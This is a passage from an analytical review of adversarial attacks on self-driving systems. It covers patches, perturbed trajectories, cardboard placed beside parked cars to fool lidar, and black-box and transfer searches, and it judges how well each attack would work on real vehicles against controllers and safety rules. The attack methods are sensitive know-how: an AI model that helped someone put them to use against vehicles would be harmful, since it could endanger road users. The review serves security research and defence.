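L = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

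In one scene at a crosswalk, the target sentence is an instruction to accelerate because the road is clear. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar measure to the image itself, altering it until its content matches a deceptive description of the scene.

Attacks that use such losses aim for a misleading explanation as well as a wrong action, which may make the error harder for a passenger to notice. But these losses measure the effect on driving even less directly than cross-entropy does. Two sentences can have similar embeddings and call for opposite actions, for instance if they differ only in the word "not". An answer can also move close to the target sentence without any change in the waypoints.

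## Evidence from closed-loop simulation and real vehicles

An attack on a predicted trajectory causes harm only if it changes how the vehicle moves. In most driving systems, a controller turns the model's waypoints into vehicle commands, and many systems add limits on steering and braking, or rules and sensors that can override the model. Because the system keeps replanning, the attacker must keep the output wrong for long enough to move the car a dangerous distance.

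### From waypoints to wheels

Planners often pass their waypoints to a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). To steer, the controller takes the aim angle e, which is the angle between the direction the car is facing and the direction of the waypoints, and computes

steering command = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of recent values of e) + K_D · (latest change in e)

The developers tune the three constants. A false angle in a single image changes the command only briefly, but one that persists builds up in the sum. A second controller sets the throttle and takes its target speed from the spacing of the waypoints.

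Cars also limit how fast the steering can turn. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in many ordinary cars. OpenPilot can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. If an attack fools the model on a single image, the steering turns by at most 1.25° before the next image arrives, which moves a car at 72 km/h sideways by no more than 0.3 mm. While the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the sideways distance grows with roughly the cube of the time, so an attack that lasts twice as long moves the car about eight times as far sideways.

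OpenPilot's firmware also blocks any command to accelerate by more than 2 m/s² or brake by more than 3.5 m/s². Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this check in a simulator for *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. At the braking limit, a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes for half a second because of one false forecast ends up 0.4 m behind where it would have been, or almost 16 m behind if the false forecasts continue for three seconds.

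Many cars also have automatic emergency braking. Chen and colleagues simulated a version that calculates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed. At 80 km/h, it starts braking when this time falls below 5.9 seconds and brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. Emergency braking only helps if the measured distance is right. Some cars take the distance from the same camera model that is under attack, while others have a separate sensor. Some cars switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is running.

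Chen and colleagues simulated all three arrangements and concluded that an independent sensor is critical. They found attacks on steering harder to counter than attacks on following distance, though very alert drivers prevented more of the resulting accidents. They inserted the false distances and curvatures directly into the model's output, so the simulations show what happens after a patch has worked but don't measure how often patches work. None of these mechanisms prevents a needless stop, although the firmware limit makes the stop gentler.

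### Braking for a lane change that never happens

Zhang and colleagues examined how one false forecast affected the planner. In a recorded scene, a car drives alongside the ego vehicle and stays in its lane. They shifted the car's positions by up to 0.5 m over three seconds, which raised the average leftward deviation of the forecasts from 0.18 m to 1.27 m. In the first three forecasts, the car appeared to cut across the ego vehicle's path.

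They then worked out the response from the published planning code of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The planner would try to stop before the point where the two paths cross. They calculated that this would take a deceleration of 12 m/s², which no car reached in a test. That exceeds both Apollo's maximum for normal driving and what ordinary tyres can manage. In practice the vehicle would brake as hard as its limits allow and still not stop before the crossing point, even though the other car was not going to cut in.

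The average deviation of 1.27 m is well below Zhang and colleagues' 1.85 m danger threshold, so that threshold is a poor guide to which errors are safe. Their training-time defence reduced the deviation by 28%, to 0.91 m, but halved the required deceleration, to 6 m/s². This planner's response depends on where and when the paths cross, and a modest change in the forecast can move that point a long way.

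They also reproduced the attack against Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. Apollo uses its own prediction model, which takes two seconds of history at ten positions a second. It braked for the faked lane change, and the project's web page, *Prediction-ADV*, describes this as a hard brake. Neither the page nor the paper gives the deceleration or the number of attempts, so the test shows that the attack can work on a complete system but not how reliably it works.

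### How often a planner crashes or leaves the road

Cao and colleagues measured how the attacks affected driving in 150 nuScenes scenes, using two planners that take forecasts as input. The first is rule-based and keeps to the middle of the lane. The second uses model-predictive control, which chooses control actions by calculating where they would take the car over the next few seconds. In what they call the open-loop setting, the ego vehicle makes one six-second plan and follows it to the end. In the closed-loop setting, it makes a new plan every half second.

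| Outcome under attack, out of 150 scenes | One plan | Replanning every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collisions, model-predictive planner | 10 | 7 |
| Left the road, rule-based planner | 0 | 0 |
| Left the road, model-predictive planner | 43 | 23 |

The planner's design determined the type of failure. The rule-based planner never left the road but could not swerve to avoid an oncoming car. The model-predictive planner could swerve, and often left the road instead of crashing.

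Replanning roughly halved the rule-based planner's collisions and the other planner's road departures. The fall from 10 collisions to 7 is too small to mean much. Replanning may not explain all of the larger falls, because the attacks also differed. In the closed-loop runs, one altered path had to cause errors in six consecutive forecasts, a requirement that Zhang and colleagues had found weakens an attack.

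The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the ego vehicle. In one published example, a false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and another vehicle hits it from behind, though a real driver might have braked. The results table also gives no collision counts for runs without an attack, so we don't know how many of the collisions would have happened anyway. The results are better evidence that false forecasts can persist through replanning than of how often they cause accidents.

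### Patches against complete driving agents

The most informative study of planners that use camera images is by Wong and colleagues, published in November 2025. They attacked three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. An agent is a complete program that turns sensor data into driving commands. In the main tests, the researchers left the agents' published code unchanged.

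The attacker has white-box access only to the agent's camera model. To make a patch, Wong and colleagues recorded camera images on five to eight drives past the chosen place. They pasted a candidate patch into the images in the right perspective and improved it with 500 rounds of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Then they placed the finished patch in the simulator and let the agent drive past it.

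| Agent | Output of its model | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch, rules disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Waypoints and control commands | Stopped | Kept its lane | Left its lane |
| NEAT | Waypoints | Stopped | Kept its lane | Still made the turn |
| Rails | Control commands | Stopped | Not tested | Not tested |

The stopping patches worked on all three agents, none of which finished its route. Wong and colleagues made a separate patch for each agent, so they showed that the method works on different agents, but not that a patch made for one would work on another.

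The stopping attack also depended on details of the simulation. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch optimised without corrections for colour and lighting. The researchers could not model CARLA's daylight accurately enough, so they switched off its effect on the patch. Sun and shade would still change how a printed patch looks.

On a straight road, the steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane, and at a right-hand bend they were meant to make it drive straight on. They changed the models' aim angles, but the cars stayed on course. Both TCP and NEAT have a GPS rule that overrides waypoints pointing too far off the route. When the researchers replaced TCP's aim angle with a constant left turn, a larger error than any patch produced, the rule still kept the car in its lane. With the rule disabled, the patches made TCP's car leave its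 lane at both places.

NEAT followed the bend even without its rules, and Wong and colleagues suggest that its PID controller was responsible. But when they disabled the rules and fed NEAT a constant false angle, the controller passed it on and the car left its lane, so the controller does not block all false angles. The patch only made NEAT's model predict a weaker right turn, and this error was probably too small or too brief to change the car's course.

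The GPS rule may explain why making the car stop was so much easier than steering it. A route point indicates the car's direction but not its speed, so a planned stop does not contradict it. Comparing the model's output with an independent source can only catch errors that the source has information about. To catch a false stop, the agent would need something like a second sensor confirming that the road ahead is clear.

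Wong and colleagues calculate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. Attacks may still be possible in most locations, and an attacker can choose where to attack. An attacker who knew the rules could also aim for a smaller angle that does not trigger them, which the study did not test. The study covered two locations and three agents from 2021 and 2022, none of which uses lidar. It shows that controllers and rules can defeat an attack, but it is too small to estimate how often they would.

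### Attacks that take the car's movement into account

A patch changes how the car moves, which changes what its camera records next. If the car drifts left, the patch appears further to the right in the next image, where it may no longer work. Sato and colleagues accounted for this feedback in their attack on OpenPilot. They printed the perturbation on what looks like a dirty road repair patch, to make the software's lane-centring function steer the car out of its lane.

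The attack starts from a recording of one ordinary drive. At each step, a bicycle model calculates where the steering would take the car, and the software shifts and rotates the recorded image to match that position. The gradient cannot pass through OpenPilot's steering controller, so the attack maximises the slope of the path the controller is supposed to follow. An Adam step then changes the patch, and a projection keeps it grey and darker than the lane markings.

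They compared this with a patch optimised for many positions and angles within a single image, without accounting for the car's response. The table shows the share of 80 recorded situations in which each patch moved the simulated car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time.

| Length of patch | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised over the whole drive | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
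| Optimised for a single image | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |

An open-loop attack can therefore succeed on every image it was designed for and still fail to change how the car drives. The successful patches were also very large. In the LGSVL simulator, Sato and colleagues used a patch 5.4 m wide and 70 m long, and OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. According to them, OpenPilot's lane centring follows the detected lane lines without checking them against a planned route. This may be why these steering attacks succeeded while those on TCP and NEAT failed.

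An attacker can also adjust the attack while the ego vehicle is moving. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the adversarial vehicle drives ahead of the ego vehicle and displays a patch on a screen. It estimates the ego vehicle's position from its own GPS readings, then adjusts its own position and changes the patch. The attacker aims to lead the ego vehicle to a chosen destination while both vehicles obey traffic lights and stop signs. In CARLA, this worked on 34 of 39 pairs of original and false routes. Because the patch travels with the ego vehicle, the attacker has far more time than with a fixed patch, which the ego vehicle passes in seconds.

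### Do complete systems reduce errors or amplify them?

*RobustE2E* concludes that driving systems amplify the weaknesses of their models as errors accumulate across components, which is nearly the opposite of what Wong and colleagues concluded. The researchers computed one perturbation on nuScenes images and added it to every camera image that the planner ST-P3 received in CARLA. The average driving score over six runs fell from 88.2 to 29.5. In one run, the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle.

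This attacker alters every camera image throughout the drive, while the patches of Wong and colleagues covered part of the view for a few seconds. The pixel budget was 0.2, which would be 51 steps out of 255 if the images use a scale from 0 to 1. The reported results include no test with random noise of the same strength, so some of the drop in performance may come from poor image quality. Other planners have differed widely in their response to precomputed perturbations in CARLA. In the MA2T test, the undefended VAD's score fell sharply and UniAD's barely changed.

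Extra sensors do not guarantee safety either. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two CARLA agents that combine cameras with lidar and GPS. They altered only the camera images, adding blur, electrical interference or faint ghost objects, and needed no access to the models' parameters. Driving scores fell by up to 99%. A low score does not necessarily mean a crash, because a car that stops and never reaches its destination also scores badly. But the result shows that adding lidar is not enough to protect a system that still relies heavily on the camera.

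Systems seem to reduce an error when they have reliable information that the attacker has not altered and that can override the model, and to amplify it when they don't. TCP has such information for direction but not for speed.

### Small vehicles in the laboratory

Most physical tests use robots the size of a toy car. *RobustE2E* used a JetBot for its real-vehicle test, on a track of about 6 square metres with junctions and traffic lights. The benchmark introduces module-wise noise, but the robot was too limited to run a planner with several modules, so the researchers attacked a simple network that outputs a single target point, using one FGSM step per image. The robot veered left or right as intended, but the researchers report only what they saw and filmed, with no success rate. The JetBot also had no navigation, so there was no route to check its steering against.

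Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran PGD live on a robot driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. They repeated each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack in each run. The attacker had already broken into the robot's software. The table compares PGD with two simpler attacks that need the same access.

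| Attack | Average change in steering | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the camera image | 0.42 | −68.5% |
| Overwriting the model's output | 0.72 | almost none |
| Dropping camera images | below 0.1 | −74.8% |

Computing ten gradient steps took so long that the robot processed fewer than a third as many images as before. Dropping images lowered the frame rate by a similar amount but hardly changed the steering, so the delay alone does not explain PGD's effect.

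The gradient may not explain it either. With the stated settings, the random start can change each input value by up to 1 unit, while ten steps of 0.01 can add at most 0.1. Most of the perturbation was therefore random noise, and the budget, about 57 on the 255 scale, was large enough for that noise to be clearly visible. A run with the random start alone would have separated the effect of the noise from that of the gradient. In any case, an actual attacker would have less reason to use this attack, because overwriting the steering command was simpler and worked better.

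*Beyond Crash* also tested its attack on a DonkeyCar, another small robot car. Such tests include real cameras, motors and delays, which simulators only approximate. But a robot at walking pace has little momentum, usually runs a much simpler model than a road car, and has no emergency braking or firmware limits like those in OpenPilot.

### Full-size cars and public roads

Sato and colleagues came closest to a complete test on a real car, but they tested the two halves of the attack separately. For the first half, they printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them from a tripod. The patch was designed to produce a steering angle of 23.4° to the left. OpenPilot computed 24.5° to the left with the patch and 0.9° to the right without it. The effect held under 12 lighting conditions, the brightest of which matched an overcast midday, a small fraction as bright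 as direct sunlight.

In the real-vehicle test, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at about 45 km/h on a rarely used dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They fed false outputs recorded in the simulator into the software at the point where the lane model's results normally arrive, rather than placing a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it.

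The Camry's safety features did not prevent any of these collisions. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, which is too late for most drivers to react. Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attribute this to cautious settings meant to avoid false alarms. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so a real barrier might have triggered the brakes. The test is strong evidence that a false path can move a real car out of its lane, but it does not show that a full-size patch would produce that path from a moving car.

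They acknowledge this gap. OpenPilot would not engage below 45 km/h in their car, they had no private test track, and they could not legally or ethically put a patch on a public road. They also tested software from 2019. The more recent studies have not closed the gap for camera planners. Bouzidi and colleagues, for instance, pasted their patches into recorded images, and the test on the Audi Q8 was open-loop.

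*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes an attack on prediction models that doesn't require the adversarial vehicle to drive a precise path. The vehicle is parked, and the attacker places small objects around it so that the ego vehicle's lidar software estimates the parked vehicle's position and heading incorrectly. PGD first finds a false position and heading that would make the parked vehicle appear to move into the ego vehicle's path. A second search then looks for object placements that produce this error.

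The false reading has to occur only once, when the ego vehicle reaches a chosen point. On nuScenes data, changing only the latest reading reduced the average distance between the parked car's forecast path and the ego vehicle's planned path from 6.3 m to 2.7 m for Trajectron++ and to 3.9 m for AgentFormer. In these tests, the objects were simulated clusters of four lidar points each. The attacker needs to know the ego vehicle's planned path but cannot know how fast the vehicle will arrive, so the researchers average the loss over several speeds.

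Tools for testing commercial cars are starting to appear. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects simulated attacks to physical vehicles, and lists models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPENG among those the platform supports. The paper gives no results of attacks on these cars.

None of these studies documents a PGD attack on the trajectory of an unsuspecting automated vehicle in public traffic. The nearest precedent Sato and colleagues describe is an earlier demonstration by the Chinese company Tencent, in which white stickers on a road without lane markings made Tesla's Autopilot follow a lane that did not exist. The stickers imitated lane lines, and Tencent did not compute them with a systematic search like PGD. When Sato and colleagues simulated false lines of this kind on roads that already had markings, the attack succeeded in only 2.5% of cases with a 12-metre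 section.

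## Experiments on how much the attacker must know

A white-box attack on a trajectory usually assumes that the attacker has five things:

1. the model's weights, and therefore its gradients
2. the exact input that the model will receive, after the ego vehicle's own detection and tracking
3. the future positions of other road users
4. enough time to finish the search before the scene changes
5. the means to carry out the result exactly, by driving the computed path or writing the computed pixels

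Critics mostly object to the first assumption, because companies keep the weights of commercial driving models private. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks that need full access impractical in real deployments. *DTP-Attack* raises the same objection.

The usual defence of the white-box assumption is Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay safe even if its design leaks. Bouzidi and colleagues say they chose white-box access to find out what a planner's design permits under the strongest attack a defender should prepare for. Gradients also helped them trace each failure to a particular stage of the planner, and they save work because one backward pass gives the effect of every pixel.

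Zhang and colleagues add that some ordinary drivers vary their speed much as the adversarial paths do, so the search can find rare failures that might also happen by chance. This is a good reason to test changes to a vehicle's path, which has few coordinates. It doesn't apply to images, because accidental camera noise is very unlikely to match a computed pattern across millions of pixel values.

A developer has the model's weights and no reason to test without them. To find out how hard the same attack would be for an outsider, researchers have to withhold information from the attacker and measure how well the attack still works.

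### Traffic, timing, execution and computing time

The future positions of other road users are the information an attacker can most easily do without. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the first three seconds of 75 city scenes and used Grip++ to forecast where other road users would move in the next three seconds. The attack kept 95% of its effect, but its goal was only to distort the forecast for the attacker's own car. An attack that pulls this forecast into the ego vehicle's path, or changes the forecast for a third vehicle, depends more on the other road users' future positions.

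The exact input is harder to know, partly because the attacker can't tell when the ego vehicle will record positions. In the constant-velocity model, moving the latest position forward by 0.2 m and the previous one back by 0.2 m shifts the 12th waypoint by 5.0 m. If the ego vehicle records both positions a quarter of a second earlier than the attacker planned, and the attacker's car moves evenly from one displacement to the next, the recorded changes are 0 and −0.1 m, and the waypoint shifts by only 1.2 m. An attacker could average the loss over several possible recording times, but the effect would probably be weaker at each one.

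Small driving errors weaken the attack less if they stay constant. In the same model, an error of 10 cm in the same direction in both positions moves the 12th waypoint by 10 cm, while errors of 10 cm in opposite directions move it by 2.5 m. A driver can therefore stay slightly to one side of the computed path and barely weaken the attack, but wavering within half a second can ruin it. Although nobody drove the paths, Tan and colleagues' attack tolerated small random errors.

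Most attacks take too long to compute for use in live traffic, including the searches of Tan and colleagues and of Bouzidi and colleagues. The attack of Zeng and colleagues takes even longer than that of Bouzidi and colleagues, at about 6.7 seconds per image. An attacker can avoid this limit by computing in advance a patch, a path or a single perturbation for all images, but must then predict the scene where it will be used.

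### Searching without gradients

Zhang and colleagues also ran their attack with particle swarm optimisation, which needs the model's forecasts but not its gradients. The search keeps ten candidate perturbations, called particles. In each round, it runs the model on all ten, measures the error in metres, and moves each particle x by a velocity v:

v ← v + 0.5 r₁ (own best − x) + 0.3 r₂ (swarm's best − x)

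x ← x + v

Here "own best" is the best perturbation the particle has found so far, "swarm's best" is the best any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Particles therefore move towards perturbations that have already worked. With up to 100 rounds, the search runs the model about 1,000 times.

On Apolloscape, the swarm and PGD produced very similar errors on all three models. The swarm's perturbations were larger overall, because the gradient helps PGD avoid changes that contribute nothing.

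Zhang and colleagues attribute the swarm's success to the small search space and the tight limits on the path. An Apolloscape history has six positions, or 12 coordinates. An attacker could estimate the whole gradient from 13 runs of the model by nudging each coordinate in turn. Even random guessing works fairly well with so few coordinates. If the output is linear, all coordinates matter equally, and the attacker moves each one to its limit in a random direction, then 1,000 guesses have a 96% chance of including at least one with 11 or more of the 12 directions right. That guess would give at least 83% of the largest possible shift.

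The same guessing fails on an image. With n equally important inputs, choosing the direction of each change at random typically achieves about 1/√n of the largest possible shift. For the 4.3 million values of a nuScenes image, that is about 0.05%, and the best of 1,000 guesses would typically reach less than 0.2%. Estimating the gradient one value at a time would take 4.3 million runs, or 100 hours at 12 runs a second. An attacker can shrink the search by changing large blocks of pixels together, or by adjusting a few settings such as the strength of a blur, but can then no longer use the fine patterns that make faint pixel changes effective.

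The similar results don't show that either method came close to the worst case, because both use the shortcut of shrinking the entire perturbation when it breaks a limit, which can stop the search early.

### An attack that uses only yes-or-no answers

*DTP-Attack* uses even less information from each run. The search learns only whether the altered path achieved its goal, such as moving the forecast at least 2 m to the left. It works as follows:

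1. Try random changes to the recorded path until one achieves the goal. This first path may be far from the original.
2. Take a random step that keeps the path at roughly the same distance from the original. If the answer becomes "no", try a smaller step.
3. Take a step straight towards the original, again shrinking it if the answer becomes "no".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path can get no closer.

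The search moves along the boundary between "yes" and "no" to find the point nearest the recorded path. In one example, the reported difference from the recorded path fell from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after 2,007. The main experiments allowed about half as many queries, 1,000 per scene, but most of the improvement in this example came within the first 300.

The attack changed the apparent manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It outperformed particle swarm optimisation, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers first ran their own attack to find how large the perturbations should be, then confined the other methods to that range.

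The restriction to yes-or-no answers matters less than it seems, because the program computes each answer from the predicted waypoints and the car's true future path. Anyone who can obtain the answer this way already has the forecast in metres and could use the swarm instead. An attacker outside the ego vehicle sees neither the forecast nor the answer. They could watch whether the vehicle brakes, but each query would require another drive past it, and the traffic would differ every time. The attack is realistic for someone who can run the same prediction software on their own computer, with or without access to its weights.

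### Attacks computed on a different prediction model

An attacker who can't query the target model can compute a perturbation on a substitute, the source model, and hope it transfers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Apolloscape with their white-box attack. Their transfer score is the error on the target model divided by the error on the source model, averaged over ADE, FDE and the four directional deviations.

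This score is hard to interpret alone, because the target makes errors even without an attack and some models are easier to attack than others. The last two columns below therefore give estimated scores for a perturbation with no effect and for a white-box attack on the target itself, both based on the average errors in the paper.

| Source model | Target model | Transfer score | No effect | Direct attack |
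|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | FQA | 64.7% | 11% | 67% |
| Grip++ | FQA | 60.8% | 11% | 75% |
| FQA | Grip++ | 42.8% | 12% | 133% |
| Trajectron++ | Grip++ | 39.5% | 10% | 90% |
| FQA | Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 8% | 155% |
| Grip++ | Trajectron++ | 15.5% | 7% | 117% |

Perturbations computed on Trajectron++ harmed FQA almost as much as a direct attack did. Perturbations computed on FQA had almost no effect on Trajectron++, and about half of the 16.5% would have been there without any attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ uses more features of the path, so a perturbation designed for a simpler model affects only some of them. An attacker without access to the target model would therefore do best to build a substitute that uses at least as many input features as the target.

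They also report that 90% of the transferred paths raised the target's error. This figure includes increases of any size, so it doesn't show that the attacks remained dangerous.

Cao and colleagues report transfer rates of at least 77% between models that share a backbone, the main part of the network. These rates can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' scores, because Cao and colleagues divide the increase in error on the target model by the increase on the source model, which leaves out the models' ordinary errors. Their task was also easier, because the models with a shared backbone were two versions of AgentFormer or two versions of Trajectron++, one with a map and one without. The rates show that an attacker who knows the architecture may not need the exact weights. Cao and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks on unseen models are feasible in the real world, but a company's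 private model could differ from the attacker's in design and training data as well as in its use of a map.

### Transfer between camera planners

For each of their four planners, Bouzidi and colleagues computed a single perturbation for all images, then added it unchanged to the other planners' images. They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the three GTRS planners. The effects within the GTRS family were small. The driving score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

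| Source | Target | Target's score, no attack | Under transferred attack | Collisions, no attack | Under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-DP | 0.87 | 0.81 | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 | 0.78 | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 | 0.80 | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 | 0.81 | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 | 0.84 | 6.3% | 7.6% |

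Direct attacks lowered the score much further, to 0.09 for GTRS-DP, 0.49 for GTRS-Aug and 0.57 for GTRS-Dense. The researchers call the transfer within the family "modest but statistically meaningful". The transferred attacks added only one to five collisions in what appear to be 79 scenes, so the collision figures alone are weak evidence.

The GTRS planners share an image encoder and the component that builds the bird's-eye-view map, which probably explains why a little of the effect carried over. DiffusionDrive has a different encoder. The researchers also cite a difference in image resolution, although they describe all four planners as using the same resolution in their set-up.

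They regard this variety of designs as an unintended barrier to black-box attacks. The barrier may be weak, since they optimised each perturbation on a single planner and used no method to improve transfer. They suggest optimising one perturbation against several planners at once, or randomly resizing the images during the search so that the result depends less on one planner's resolution. Until someone tests such methods, the near-zero results apply only to this simple form of transfer.

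### Access to part of the model

Zeng and colleagues describe their attack, Adversarial Flow Matching, as a grey-box method that only requires knowing that the driving model contains a transformer. In their threat model, however, the attacker also has the gradients of the transformer that processes the images, and lacks only the later part of the model that turns its features into a path.

The attack uses an image generator that compresses a camera image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Over 50 Adam steps, the attack changes the code and the way the generator decodes it to make the transformer's features differ as much as possible from the normal ones. It gives extra weight to the lower part of the view, where the road usually is, and to the areas the transformer relies on most. Because the generator produces natural-looking images, the changes are hard to see.

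With this access, the attack succeeded in 69% to 88% of cases on two planners, TransFuser and SimLingo. Success meant a collision, leaving the road or straying too far from the lane. PGD succeeded more often in all four test conditions, at 85% to 97%, but altered the images more visibly. In closed-loop tests of SimLingo in CARLA, Zeng and colleagues altered one image in ten, and the vehicle completed 17% of its route on average, compared with 100% without an attack. A simulator can pause until each altered image is ready, but at 12 images a second a real attacker would need a new one every 0.8 seconds.

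The claim that the attacker needs to know only about the transformer is based on transfer tests, where the results were much weaker. Attacks computed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in 12.8% of cases, compared with 8.4% for PGD. Attacks computed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7% of cases, slightly below PGD's 50.7%.

Even the higher figure may not reflect a shared weakness. All six methods in that test had success rates between 45% and 51%. One of them, which only changes colours, succeeded in 45% of cases when computed on TransFuser and transferred to SimLingo, but in only 25% to 32% when computed directly on SimLingo. A transferred attack should not beat a direct one, so much of the effect probably comes from differences between the test images or from poorer image quality. Testing random changes of the same size would help to separate these causes.

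The grey-box assumption is more plausible for planners built on a public vision model. SimLingo, for example, is based on InternVL2, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could compute the perturbation using those weights, although further training for driving may have changed them enough to weaken the attack.

### Objects beside a parked car

In the 2025 conference paper *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues present an attack that doesn't require precise driving. They argue that limited positioning accuracy and varying roads make it difficult to drive a computed path exactly. Like the lidar attack published in 2024, theirs places objects near a parked vehicle, here pieces of cardboard, to make the ego vehicle misjudge the parked vehicle's position and heading.

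The 2024 attack falsified only the latest reading. Yu and colleagues object that such an error is brief and that the model can easily filter it out. Their method falsifies several successive readings in two stages:

1. PGD works back from the latest reading. For each one, it finds the false position and heading that bring the parked vehicle's forecast path closest to the ego vehicle's planned path.
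2. A particle swarm then searches for cardboard positions that make the lidar software produce those false readings. Its loss compares the positions, the headings and the overall shape of the false path.

The swarm treats each piece of cardboard as a single point, so the attacker only has to cover that point with some part of the real piece. The piece's size and angle therefore matter less. Yu and colleagues report that varying the conditions weakened the attack by less than 25% in tests on nuScenes data.

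The attack is easier to carry out, but the attacker needs to know more about the ego vehicle's software. PGD requires the prediction model's gradients, the second stage requires the output of the detection and tracking software, and the loss requires the ego vehicle's planned path. Yu and colleagues suggest obtaining the model by reverse engineering or from open-source software, and report that the placements also work in a black-box setting. The attacker can do all the computing beforehand, so time is not an obstacle, which is true of few attacks.

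### Cloud connections and public weights

Al Islam and El-Wakeel used a small robot car to study cloud-assisted driving, in which the vehicle sends camera images to a remote server for processing. An attacker could alter the images in transit without breaking into the vehicle, but would have to defeat the connection's encryption. Intercepting the images also does not reveal the weights of the model that processes them.

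A remote model may also be easier to query. Someone with a legitimate account could send it altered images and record the outputs, which is all a black-box search needs. However, the operator could limit the number of requests or notice many near-identical images from one customer.

Public weights remove the first assumption. OpenPilot is the clearest example in use on roads, because its developer, comma.ai, publishes the trained driving model with the code. An attacker can compute a perturbation on the same weights and test it in their own car. Sato and colleagues' attack relied on this access. The attacker still has to know which version the victim has installed, and results for the 2019 software may not apply to later models.

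Baidu also publishes Apollo, which Zhang and colleagues attacked in a simulator. Their result applies to the public version 6.0, and the software in Baidu's own robotaxis may differ.

There is less evidence that the other planners are used in vehicles on the road. Bouzidi and colleagues write that generative planning is already part of commercial systems, and name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos. But the Cosmos paper they cite is about generating synthetic driving data, and neither example shows that a company uses DiffusionDrive or a GTRS planner in its cars. Attacks also transfer poorly between those two families, which is a reason not to assume that they would work on a private planner of similar design.

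### What a white-box figure measures

The probability that an attack causes harm on the road is roughly a product of three others:

P(harm) = P(someone tries) × P(they can carry it out) × P(harm if they do)

A closed-loop white-box test can help estimate the last factor for the scenes and limits tested. An open-loop test only shows how wrong the output becomes. None of these experiments estimates how many people would try an attack, or how many of those could obtain the weights, predict the input and deliver the perturbation. Bouzidi and colleagues report collisions in 38% of scenes for DiffusionDrive, given an attacker who has full knowledge of the planner and has already rewritten the front camera's image.

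The figure therefore measures the model's weakness under stated constraints. It can overestimate what a real attacker would achieve, because the test supplies knowledge that the attacker may lack. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, in which case the figure underestimates the weakness. Developers can still use it to compare two versions of a model, as long as they attack both with the same limits and adapt the search to each.
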